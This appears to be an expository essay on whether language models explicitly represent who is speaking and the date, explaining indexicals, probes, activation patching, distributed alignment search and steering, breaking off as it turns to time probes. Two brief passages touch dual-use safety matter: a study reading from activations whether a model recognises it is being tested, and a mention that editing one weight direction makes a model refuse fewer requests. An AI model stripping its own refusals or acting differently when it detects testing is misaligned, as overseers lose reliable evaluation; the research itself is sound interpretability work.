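# Whether language models explicitly represent who is speaking and when

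## What would count as explicitly representing who is speaking and when?

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, computes how probable each possible next fragment of a text is. The right continuation depends partly on *contextual variables*, which are facts about the text's situation, such as who is speaking, to whom, and on what date. Models handle these variables well enough to hold long conversations with people, but their good replies don't show how they do this. A model might compute the speaker and the date, hold each in an identifiable internal state, and use that state wherever the speaker or the date matters. It might also have no such states, and produce fitting replies through many separate associations between particular words and particular continuations. Experiments can help decide between these two possibilities, but only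 once it is clear what it takes for a system to represent something.

### One conversation, six things to track

Suppose the company behind a chat assistant puts a line at the top of a conversation giving the date as 12 March 2026. Below it, a user named Marta writes that her former landlord, Mr Novak, sent her a letter in February 2023, and she quotes part of it: "The December storm broke the roof and I am repairing it now. I will return your deposit in May." Then she adds: "I still have no money. What can I do now?"

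A sensible reply would begin with something like "You can write to him and demand the deposit, which he should have paid back in May 2023." This reply changes the pronoun and tense of Mr Novak's sentence and adds a year. A model has to be sensitive to six things to get all of this right.

| What has to be tracked | Its value in Marta's conversation |
|---|---|
| Who wrote a passage | The company (the date line), Marta (her message), Mr Novak (the sentences she copied) |
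| Whether the model wrote it | No for everything so far; yes for the reply, including its opening words while the rest is still to come |
| Whom "I" refers to | Mr Novak inside the quotation, Marta outside it, the assistant in the reply |
| When an event happened | December 2022 for the storm; May 2023 for the promised repayment |
| When someone wrote a text | February 2023 for the letter; 12 March 2026 for the message |
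| What the present date is | 12 March 2026 |

These are easy to confuse because most of them coincide in a simple chat, but they can easily differ. Chat software marks each turn with a *role tag*, which labels text as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. Mr Novak's sentences appear under the user's tag, although Marta, the user, did not write them. A developer can place words under the assistant's tag that the model never generated. In a novel, "I" can refer to a murderer rather than the novelist. The dates can differ too. The repayment was in the future when Mr Novak wrote, but it is almost three years in the past when Marta writes. A model that mistook the date of the letter for the present date would advise her to wait until May.

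### Why "I" and "now" differ from ordinary facts

Words such as "I", "you", "now" and "yesterday" are *indexicals*, meaning that their reference depends on who speaks and when. The philosopher David Kaplan gave the best-known account of them in "Demonstratives", which he circulated in the 1970s and published in 1989. Kaplan distinguished the content of a sentence, what a speaker claims with it on one occasion, from its character, the rule that determines its content on each occasion. If a context *c* consists of a speaker, a time, a place and a possible world, the character of "I" is the function that maps *c* to its speaker, and the character of "now" maps *c* to its time. All English speakers share these rules, but the rules determine a referent only when applied to a context.

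Marta's conversation contains several contexts, so "now" means February 2023 in the letter and March 2026 in her own question. Direct quotation keeps the original context. If Marta had reported the letter indirectly, she would have written that he was repairing the roof *then*, and the pronoun, tense and adverb would all have shifted to her context. A model therefore needs the right speaker and time for each passage, rather than a single pair for the whole transcript.

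John Perry also argued, in "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" (1979), that no description of a person or a time, however full, can replace the beliefs we express with "I" and "now" in explaining why people act. Someone can accept the description without recognising that it applies to them or to the present moment. Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that someone was making a mess, but he changed his behaviour only when he came to believe that *he* was making it. In his example for time, a professor knows that a meeting starts at noon but stays in his chair until he comes to believe that it starts *now*.

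Perry wrote about people's beliefs, but part of his lesson applies to language models even if they have no beliefs. A model could have an internal state that encodes "the header contains the date 12 March 2026" and still not use that date as the value of "now". Similarly, a state that marks a passage as written by an assistant with a certain name differs from one that marks it as the model's own output. In both cases, the question is whether the state has the right effect on what the model does next.

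Indexicals also refer to different things in different training texts. Texts that name the current year give many different years, most of them correct at the time of writing, whereas nearly all texts that name the capital of France give the same city.

### Where in a model such a variable could be

A model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a survey of the philosophical debates, developers train it by next-token prediction. For each position in a text the model computes

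P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible token given the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix how strongly its parts affect one another, so that the model's predictions improve. The process runs over trillions of words.

Inside the network each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, that is the same wherever the token occurs. The vector passes through a stack of *layers* which refine it in the light of the surrounding text. The vector that the model computes at one token and one layer is an *activation*. Layers add to what they receive instead of replacing it:

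vector after a layer = vector before it + the layer's output.

At each token, a running sum called the *residual stream* passes up through the network's layers. Whatever a layer adds to it remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Information moves between tokens by *attention*. From each token's activation, the model computes three more vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It scores how well the current token's query matches the key of each token so far, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention at "it" can bring in information from "class". A model that generates text takes information only from the current token and earlier ones. Since the keys and values of earlier tokens no longer change, the model stores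 them and reuses them at each step.

A model could hold a variable such as the speaker in two different places. The residual stream could carry it, so that the vector for every token in Mr Novak's sentences encodes that he is speaking, or it could stay in the stored keys and values of a few tokens, such as the role tag or the words "sent me a letter", and attention could retrieve it when the model needs to predict a pronoun. A researcher who looked only at the current token could miss a variable stored in the second way.

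A model's weights stay fixed from one conversation to the next, so they cannot represent the fact that Marta is speaking now. In Kaplan's terms, the weights can contain the character of "I", but the context has to come from the activations. The present date is partly an exception, because when a prompt contains no date, the weights can still bias the model towards a particular year based on its training texts.

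The kind of model also matters. A *base model* is trained only to predict internet-scale text, and it continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an *instruction-tuned* model by training it further on examples of requests and good responses, and usually on human rankings of its answers. A base model should treat 1995 as the present when it continues a newspaper article from that year, but an instruction-tuned model should not do so when it answers a question about the article.

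### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation in "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982), and Spitzer takes up the distinction in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016). An explicit representation is a physical item in a system that has a content and that the system can interpret and use. A system implicitly represents whatever follows logically from what it represents explicitly. For example, someone who has "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly has "Eeyore has ears", even if they have never thought about Eeyore's ears. Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. Engineers built its circuits to produce the right answers, so it answers "4" to "2 + 2" without looking up any rule of arithmetic. Spitzer notes that a calculator that worked from a stored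 table of sums would represent those sums explicitly.

All three are possible in Marta's case. The model might have a state that stands for Mr Novak as speaker and stays active throughout his two sentences. It might have only two separate states, one for "these words are inside the quotation marks" and another for "the quotation comes from Novak's letter", which together imply the speaker. Or its weights might just make "he" more probable in the reply when a quoted first-person sentence follows "he sent me a letter".

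Even the strongest defenders of explicit representation allow that rules can be tacit. Steiner recounts Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's reason in *Mental Explicitness* (2005): a system that needed a stated rule to apply each rule would never get started, so some rules have to be hardwired. But Fodor did require the contents on which the rules operate to be explicit whenever they cause anything. By this standard, a language model doesn't need to contain a sentence that defines the word "I". The interesting question is whether it explicitly represents the particular values, such as whether the speaker is Marta or Novak and whether the year is 2023 or 2026.

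Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, made explicitness a matter of degree, whereas Dennett's categories suggest sharp boundaries. On Kirsh's view, which Steiner quotes and criticises, explicitness concerns how quickly a system can access and use information. For example, the numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, but anyone who has only the phrase must calculate to find out which number it is.

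A network's internal state can contain enough information to identify the speaker without representing the speaker explicitly. Suppose the user and the assistant strictly alternate, starting with the user, and the network's state counts the turns. The count determines who is speaking, since odd turns are the user's and even turns are the assistant's. But no cut-off on the count separates the two speakers, and any later part of the network that needed to identify the speaker would have to work out whether the count was odd or even.

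One can put this in figures. Yetman, in *Representation in large language models* (2025), measures the information that one variable carries about another by their mutual information,

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X), the entropy of X, is the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X | Y) is the surprise that is left for someone who already has Y. With two equally likely speakers, H(X) is one bit. The turn count removes all of it, so it carries one full bit, the most that anything could. But so does the raw text of the conversation, before the network has computed anything. Later layers can never carry more information about the speaker than the tokens they started from. They can only put it into a more usable form, and a researcher who reports that an activation "contains" the speaker has so far reported very little.

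For this reason, Yetman says that a state carrying information must meet three further conditions to count as a representation. The system must be able to use the information, using it must enable behaviour that still works when circumstances change slightly, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism that produces that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but it does not represent the ink, because nobody's route depends on it.

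Usability alone is not quite enough either. Steiner objects that Kirsh's approach describes what a system can access but neglects what is present in it. The approach would count a piece of knowledge as explicit even while it lies unused in a network's connection weights, stored in the same weights as thousands of other pieces. He requires a distinct structure that occurs at the time in question and has the function of carrying that content. The structure may be spread over many units that also serve other purposes, as long as it is not identical to the structure for something else. This fits language models well, since the natural candidates there are almost always patterns across thousands of numbers rather than single numbers.

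A workable definition combines parts of both views. An *explicit representation* of a contextual variable is an identifiable internal state that stands for the variable's value, that a simple readout can recover, and that later computation uses. An *implicit representation* is information that can be derived from the model's state or that shows in its behaviour, but that no single state stands for. This covers both what Dennett called implicit and what he called tacit.

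### Five tests

The most basic test is to train a *probe*, a small classifier or regression, to predict the speaker or the date from the model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed coefficient, adds up the products and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the variable from other information in the activations. For example, it could work out the speaker from whether the turn count is odd or even, and its success wouldn't show that the model represents the speaker explicitly.

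A readout that works may be responding to something that only correlates with who is speaking. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) retells the case of an image classifier that recognised horses reliably until researchers found that it was responding to a watermark on every horse picture in the data. Writing style could mislead a readout of the speaker in the same way, because users ask short questions and make typing errors, while assistants write tidy paragraphs with lists. The readout therefore has to keep working when the wording and topic change. For example, a probe trained on tenants' complaints should still identify the speaker in a discussion of recipes, even when the user writes tidy paragraphs and the assistant asks short questions.

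Neither result shows that the model uses the state. To test this, researchers intervene on the state, for instance by *activation patching*, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the matching one from another run. Millière and Buckner call the two requirements the information condition and the use condition, and illustrate them with grammatical number. If a state represents whether a subject is singular or plural, removing that information should disrupt verb agreement. Almost any damage to a network changes its output somehow, so the change must also be the one that the supposed content predicts. Changing the speaker state at "I am repairing it" from Novak to Marta should change who is repairing the roof in the model's reply, and leave the storm and the deposit unchanged.

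A genuine representation must be able to be wrong, as Millière and Buckner point out, so a model's mistakes can help test whether it represents the speaker. Suppose the model attributes Mr Novak's promise to Marta. If the probe reads "Marta" at that moment, and changing the state to "Novak" also corrects the reply, there is good reason to think that the model had misrepresented the speaker. If the probe reads "Novak" while the reply is wrong, either the error arose elsewhere or the state didn't represent the speaker in the first place.

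A further test is whether the model uses the same internal state for different tasks. Steiner reports that Andy Clark measured explicitness by ease of use and variety of uses. The present date should affect the tense of a verb, someone's age, how long a debt is overdue and the answer to "What year is it?" If one state governs all of these, a single intervention should shift them together. If each task has its own state, a model could pass the readout, rewording and intervention tests on every task without having a single representation of the present date, which is different from having no representation of it at all.

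The last criterion is recombination. A *structured representation* is built from reusable parts whose arrangement matters. With ten speakers and ten dates, a model that has a part for each speaker and each date needs only twenty parts to cover all hundred combinations, and it can handle a speaker and a date that never occurred together in its training. A model that learned each combination separately would need a hundred parts and couldn't handle a new combination. Arrangement matters because "Novak wrote that Marta owes money" and "Marta wrote that Novak owes money" have the same parts but different meanings. People who can understand one can understand the other, and this regularity is a main argument for the *language of thought*, the hypothesis that people think in an inner code that combines symbols much as sentences combine words.

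By the definition above, a state is an explicit representation if it passes the readout, rewording and intervention tests. A model might explicitly represent the speaker without shared use or recombination. A failed test does not rule out a representation, since a linear probe can fail because the model encodes the variable along a curve, and an intervention can fail because the network keeps a second copy elsewhere.

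### What to expect before looking

There is a good argument that training should produce such variables. Suppose the next word is always "my" when one person is speaking and "your" when another is, and each speaks half the time. Without information about the speaker, a predictor can do no better than give each word a probability of one half, which means a loss of one bit each time, while tracking the speaker reduces that loss to zero. Pronouns, tenses, names, opinions and spelling all depend on the speaker or the date, so tracking these reduces loss throughout the training text. The architecture also favours a shared variable, because a layer can add information about the speaker to the residual stream once and every later layer can use it. Training a model only to predict the next token doesn't rule out such variables. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for mistaking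 the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that training corrects a model's outputs but doesn't dictate how the model produces them. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers fit a rule that cats have pointy ears and dogs have floppy ones, but they fit a rule about pupil shape equally well. We can't tell from its behaviour on the usual pictures which rule, if either, describes what happens inside. Similarly, a model could answer Marta without a variable for the speaker. A question mark under a user's tag makes "You can" a likely opening, a name near "sent me a letter" makes "he" likely, and a verb near "2023" tends to be in the past tense. Each association is crude, but a large network can hold a great many of them. Attention can also fetch the role tag directly wherever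 it matters, without an intermediate summary.

Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models produce text absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. This makes it hard to defend, if taken literally, some critics' stronger view that models are little more than look-up tables with an element of chance, which Yetman sets out to refute. Millière and Buckner take more seriously the view that models succeed on cases close to their training examples and fail further away, and they grant that small changes of phrasing can make performance collapse. The local associations that might be enough in Marta's case would produce the same pattern.

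The answer may differ among the six items in the table. A role tag often marks who wrote a passage, while the present date frequently has no marker.

The two expectations differ most clearly when the cues conflict. Suppose Marta's conversation keeps its date line of March 2026, but she pastes in ten news reports from 2023, all in the present tense. If one internal state represents the present date, then the tenses in the reply, the age of the debt and the answer to "What year is it?" should all fit the same year, even if that year is wrong. If the model relies on separate associations instead, it might correctly give the year as 2026 and in the next sentence tell Marta that her deposit is due in May.

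## How do researchers find such a variable and test whether the model uses it?

The usual way to look for a state that stands for the speaker is to collect activations from texts whose speakers the researcher already knows, and to fit a probe to them. Let *h* be the activation at one token of Mr Novak's sentence "I am repairing it now", at one layer. A linear probe for two possible speakers computes

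P(speaker is Novak | h) = σ(w · h + b).

Here *w* lists the probe's weights, w · h is the weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, *b* is a constant, and the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a probability. We can picture *w* as a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. For more than two speakers, the probe has a separate list of weights for each.

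Training the probe changes only *w* and *b*, not the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on texts it wasn't trained on, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit coincidental patterns in its training texts. Repeating this at every layer shows where in the network the speaker becomes easy to identify from the activations.

### How much of the score belongs to the probe?

Even on new texts, a high score may owe something to the probe's own computation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how much a probe can do by itself. They studied parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in an early language model called ELMo. Alongside the real task they set the probe a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary received a random part of speech and kept it wherever it occurred. The model had no reason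 to represent these arbitrary labels, so a probe could do well only by memorising them word by word. The gap between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more powerful probe was almost no better at the real task but far better at memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about the model. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second, but those on the second were more selective.

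*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, still presents selectivity as the baseline check. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), however, argues that the control task doesn't resemble a language task well. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but only one of these in the control task, so the best way to solve the control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels. By this measure it would be the least selective of the probes compared, although other evidence suggested the opposite. A probe may score well on random labels because they depend on which word is present, and activations can carry plenty of information about that.

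A control is more useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a state from a model's written-out reasoning will help when researchers patch it in. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. To test for this, the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

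The same control would expose the turn-counting shortcut for speakers. When the user speaks first and turns strictly alternate, the third turn of every chat belongs to the user, so shuffling speaker labels among third turns changes nothing. The control probe would do as well as the real one, so researchers could not use these chats to tell whether a probe reads the speaker or the turn number.

### Speaker or style?

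In ordinary chats, the user and the assistant always write in different styles, so a probe trained to tell them apart may learn to detect either the speaker or the style. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. The first is +1 when the user is speaking and −1 when the assistant is. The second is +1 for casual writing and −1 for tidy paragraphs. In ordinary chats, only (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) occur, so a probe can classify every turn correctly by reading the first number, the second, or their average. A probe would also score perfectly on a model that had only the second number and represented nothing about the speaker beyond style.

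Only texts with tidy users and casual assistants can show whether a probe detects the speaker or the style. More ordinary chats have the same correlation between speaker and style, and a standard control task measures what the probe can memorise. For a tidy user, the activation is (+1, −1), where the first number represents the speaker and the second the style. A probe for the speaker predicts "user", a probe for style predicts "assistant", and the average of the two values is zero.

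Researchers may underestimate how strongly a probe depends on the texts used to build it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined attempts to read from activations whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. These studies subtract the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce a test, and use the difference as the direction instead of training a classifier. Noël built 36 pairs of framings around identical task texts. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on different halves of the texts, were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37. On four models from one family, whether larger models seemed better or worse at recognising tests depended on the framing, with correlations between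 +0.94 and −0.82.

Noël's claim is about the measuring method and leaves open whether models represent being tested. The same concern applies to measuring how models represent speakers. A direction that separates users from assistants in one collection of chats may mostly reflect features of that collection, so a convincing result needs several collections that differ in everything except who is speaking.

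### Predicting activations from the variables

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, turned the probe around. Their *encoding probe* is a regression that takes the variables as input and predicts the activation. It starts with all the variables, then leaves one out and fits again. The rise in error shows what that variable contributed beyond the others:

contribution of speaker = unexplained variance without speaker − unexplained variance with all variables.

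They tried it on wav2vec2, a model that processes recorded speech, where the speaker is a voice reading an audiobook. An ordinary probe recovered the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, after correcting for unequal group sizes. Speech sounds and acoustic features such as pitch each contributed more to the activations than speaker identity did, so the higher probe accuracy for speakers did not mean that the model mainly represented them. Speaker identity dominated the model's top layers only after further training to identify speakers.

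A variable can therefore be easy to read and still account for little of an activation. It might still matter a great deal to the model's behaviour, since a small component can have large effects. Shen and colleagues say that their method remains observational, so it does not test for such effects. The method also cannot separate speaker from style in ordinary chat data. If the two always vary together, leaving out either one raises the error very little, because the other can take its place.

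Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, also predict activations from known contents, but they build a structure into the prediction. In "the actor will see the chef", each word has a vector *f* and each position, such as subject or object, has a vector *r*. The predicted activation is a linear transformation of

f(actor) ⊗ r(subject) + f(see) ⊗ r(verb) + f(chef) ⊗ r(object),

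where ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. This accounted for over 60% of the variance at the final full stop in three large language models, on sentences with one fixed pattern. It also offers a reason why linear probes work. If the position vectors are linearly independent, a linear operation on the sum recovers whichever word fills a given position, and probes that Zhang and McCoy calculated this way performed about as well as trained ones. The method bears on recombination, since it predicts activations from parts rather than from whole sentences.

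### Activation patching, step by step

All of these methods observe activations without changing them. Activation patching intervenes on them, and it needs two prompts that differ in the variable and in as little else as possible, for instance:

- Novak wrote to Marta: "I am repairing the roof." The person repairing the roof is
- Marta wrote to Novak: "I am repairing the roof." The person repairing the roof is

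The experiment has four steps.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt in which Novak is the writer, and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the contrasting run, the model processes the prompt in which Marta is the writer.
3. The model processes the contrasting prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at a chosen token and layer with the stored one from the clean run. Later layers then compute as usual from the altered state.
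4. The researcher scores how far the answer has moved from "Marta" towards "Novak".

The score uses *logits*, the raw numbers that a model assigns to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The logit difference, LD, is the logit of "Novak" minus the logit of "Marta". Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, normalise it as follows:

recovery = (LD patched − LD contrasting) / (LD clean − LD contrasting).

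In an invented example, the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, which makes "Novak" about 55 times as probable as "Marta". It is −2.0 in the contrasting run, where "Marta" is about 7 times as probable. After the swap it is 2.5. The recovery is then

(2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75.

A recovery of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it completely restored the clean answer. Values outside this range are possible.

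The meaning of the 0.75 depends on where the activations were swapped. Patching the names in the earliest layers is nearly the same as changing the names in the prompt. Patching the words inside the quotation marks is more informative because those words are the same in both prompts. The activations at "repairing" can differ only because the model has carried something over from the opening words, so a recovery of 0.75 there would mean that later computation uses that information. If patching the quotation had no effect, but patching the names in later layers still did, the model would probably be using attention to retrieve the writer's name when it produces an answer.

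The swap might still have transferred something other than the speaker's identity. Novak is the first person mentioned in the clean prompt and Marta in the contrasting one, so the state could represent the first name mentioned rather than the speaker. Patching therefore needs varied wording as much as probing does. For example, a prompt that begins "Marta had a letter from Novak" separates these two possibilities.

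Li and colleagues made patching a more demanding test by deriving in advance the pattern of patching and probing results that each of four candidate algorithms would produce. They trained models to track the order of objects through a series of rearrangements. Of the four algorithms, the models consistently learned one of two. Both combine rearrangements in a structured way, but one first rules out some answers with a heuristic, checking whether the number of swaps is even or odd. A model can thus use a structured mechanism and a heuristic together, and might do the same when tracking speakers and dates.

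### Swapping only the speaker

An *interchange intervention* is the same kind of swap, used to test a more exact hypothesis. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that uses the variable and that the model might implement: set SPEAKER to the writer of the quotation, then replace "I" with SPEAKER. The algorithm predicts how the answer should change when SPEAKER takes its value from another text. If that text is a letter in which Ivana writes "I have sold the car", the new answer should be that Ivana is repairing the roof. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of test pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer after the matching swap.

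Replacing the entire activation would usually fail this test, because it would bring the car along with Ivana. The researcher needs to swap only the part that carries the speaker. That part is likely to be a *subspace*, meaning a direction or a small set of directions that cuts across all the numbers in the activation. *Distributed alignment search*, a method due to Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns which subspace to swap. For a single direction *d* of length one, the swap is

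new h = base h + d (d · (source h − base h)).

The swap takes the difference between the two activations, keeps only the part along the direction *d*, and adds it to the base activation. Training adjusts *d*, but not the model's weights, until the model's answers after the swap match the algorithm's. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

A successful interchange shows that the model uses the variable, which a probe alone cannot show. In the two-number model above, a probe that reads the style number could be mistaken for one that reads the speaker. Swapping the style number would not change who is repairing the roof, so that number would fail the interchange test for the speaker.

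### Knockouts and steering

A *knockout* removes a state instead of replacing it. The researcher can set a whole component to zero or to its average, or erase a single direction:

new h = h − d (d · h).

If the model relies on this direction for the speaker, erasing it should reduce the model's accuracy in choosing between Novak and Marta to chance, but the model should still answer correctly that somebody is repairing a roof. This knockout tests whether the model needs the state, since a probe may easily read information that the model can do without. Any damage can lower performance, so a fair test compares the result with that of erasing a random direction in the same place.

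Steering adds a vector, often the average activation when Novak is speaking minus the average when Marta is:

new h = h + α v,

where α sets the strength. Steering tests whether the state is enough to change behaviour. Once researchers have computed *v*, they can add it in any conversation without a matching second prompt, which makes it convenient for checking whether one state governs several tasks. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, mention a well-known neighbouring case from safety research, in which editing one direction out of a model's weights makes it refuse fewer requests.

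### A swap that creates its own effect

Interventions can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping a subspace can produce the expected answer through a route that the model wasn't using. Another invented model, with two numbers per activation, illustrates their argument. The first number is +1 for Novak and −1 for Marta, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second number, but it is 0 for both speakers. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

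Copying Novak's whole activation into Marta's run changes (−1, 0) into (+1, 0), but the answer stays the same because later layers don't use the first number. Suppose we instead swap only the part along the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the activations is (2, 0), and its portion along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the new activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second number was 0 in both runs but is now 1. Later layers respond to it, so the answer can change to "Novak". Distributed alignment search looks for directions that change the answer, so it would find the diagonal and seem to have located the speaker.

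Makelov and colleagues found this in a real model that had to name the recipient in sentences where two people are together and one gives something to the other. They studied an MLP layer, a part of the network that processes each token separately, which earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to this task. Patching along a learned direction in that layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the layer's whole activation did not reduce it.

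Wu and colleagues, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recount, replied that such effects can be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That may be right about what a network could do, but showing that the model uses a speaker variable in ordinary conversation takes more evidence. The problem also doesn't discredit subspace patching in general, because Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream for the same task and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism.

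Tanyel and Ayvaz turned the comparison with whole-state patching into a routine check. They proved that, under a linear approximation of the network's response, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In the invented model, patching along the diagonal raises the second number by 1 and patching along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 1, so swapping the whole state has no effect.

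Learned directions often change a model's answer more than copying the whole state does. In one small model that judged film reviews, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer about three times as far. Across six small models, copying the whole state had no clear positive effect at 4,630 places. The learned direction had one at 4,300 of them, although most of these effects were small. This was largely because the training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

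They recommend reporting every learned effect beside the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place. If swapping the whole state has no effect there, the learned effect is not evidence that the model uses that place. For speakers, the check works best with pairs of prompts that differ in little besides the speaker, like the two roof prompts. With Ivana's car, the whole-state swap would fail for an unrelated reason.

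### Activations the model would never produce

The activation (0, 1) in the invented model resembles neither speaker's, and other interventions can also produce activations unlike natural ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations in a given context but becomes active and influences behaviour under an intervention. Steering with a large α risks triggering such pathways because it can push activations far beyond their usual range.

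To measure how often interventions succeed in this way, Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in pretrained models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before, and Liu knew which interventions depended on them. When the pathways were visible in single units, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes on a gender task ran mainly through them. The search still succeeded when Liu kept it out of the subspace that the model actually used.

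Liu deliberately built in the pathways, so these percentages don't measure how common the problem is in ordinary models. Unnatural activations can also be harmless if they differ from natural ones only in ways that don't affect behaviour. Liu's test for interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism worked well when a pathway made single units active outside their normal range. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a learned swap can open a hidden pathway even though it never moves an activation further than the natural difference between the two runs, so checking only the size of a change is not enough.

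### Backup pathways

The opposite error is to miss a variable that the model uses. McGrath and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that when researchers disable one component, later components that are normally inactive can perform its function. Disabling the speaker state at the quotation might then change nothing, because a later layer retrieves the name from "Novak wrote".

Researchers therefore need to intervene in several places together. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe a limiting case, in which researchers swap a layer's activations at every token between prompts of equal length. Everything after that layer depends on those activations, so the swap must have the full effect of changing the prompt. If swapping the whole layer gives a recovery of 1 but swapping the activations at any single token gives almost nothing, the information is stored in several copies or spread over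 several tokens. Researchers can then swap the activations at groups of tokens to find out which.

### Mappings that fit any model

Distributed alignment search normally looks for straight directions. More flexible mappings between activations and variables could also find a variable that a model stores along a curve. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if there is no limit on the mapping's flexibility, any network can count as implementing any algorithm, under fairly mild assumptions. If an activation preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough mapping can recover the input, compute the algorithm's result itself and produce whichever activation makes the network give the right answer. An overly powerful probe has the same problem, but this mapping also passes an intervention test.

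The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, but in experiments flexible mappings also succeeded on untrained networks. On the sentences about giving something to someone, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's performance did.

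Allowing only linear mappings therefore solves the problem, but it assumes something about how models store information and will miss variables that don't fit. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible the mapping should be. But their proof shows only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data and have it work on new cases. So a mapping for speakers or dates should succeed on wordings and topics absent from its training, and it should fail on the same network with random weights.

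The table shows what each method can contribute to the five tests from the previous section.

| Method | Readout | Rewording | Intervention | Shared use | Recombination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes, with a control task | Yes, if the texts separate speaker from style | No | No; it can only show that one direction is readable in several tasks | Partly, by reading speaker–date pairs absent from training |
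| Encoding probe | Shows how much of the activation the variable explains | Partly; it allows for correlated variables that the researcher includes | No | No | Partly, by predicting activations for new pairs |
| Activation patching | No | Yes, with varied pairs of prompts | Yes; it shows that a state at one place affects the answer | Yes, if one swap changes several kinds of answer | Weakly; a whole-state swap moves other content too |
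| Interchange with distributed alignment search | Finds a candidate subspace | Yes, on new pairs | Yes, if the effect also passes the whole-state check | Yes, if a subspace from one task works in another | Yes, if swaps create new pairs and the answers follow |
| Knockout | No | Yes, across varied prompts | Yes; it tests whether the model needs the state | Yes, if several tasks fail together | No |
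| Steering | No | Yes, across varied prompts | Partly; it shows that the state can change behaviour, not that it normally does | Yes, if one vector shifts several tasks | Partly, by adding a speaker vector and a date vector together |

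## Do models place people, events and texts on an internal timeline?

Dates are easier to look for inside a model than speakers are, because reference books list the correct dates. A date probe works like the speaker probe but predicts a number instead of choosing between people. If a model has an internal timeline, its activations for Cleopatra, Dante and Carl Sagan should lie in that order along some direction, and a probe should be able to find it.

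Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for it in Llama-2, a family of base models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They ran tens of thousands of names, titles and headlines through each model and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each. Then they fitted a ridge regression, which chooses the probe's weights *w* to minimise

Σ (true date − w · h)² + λ (w · w).

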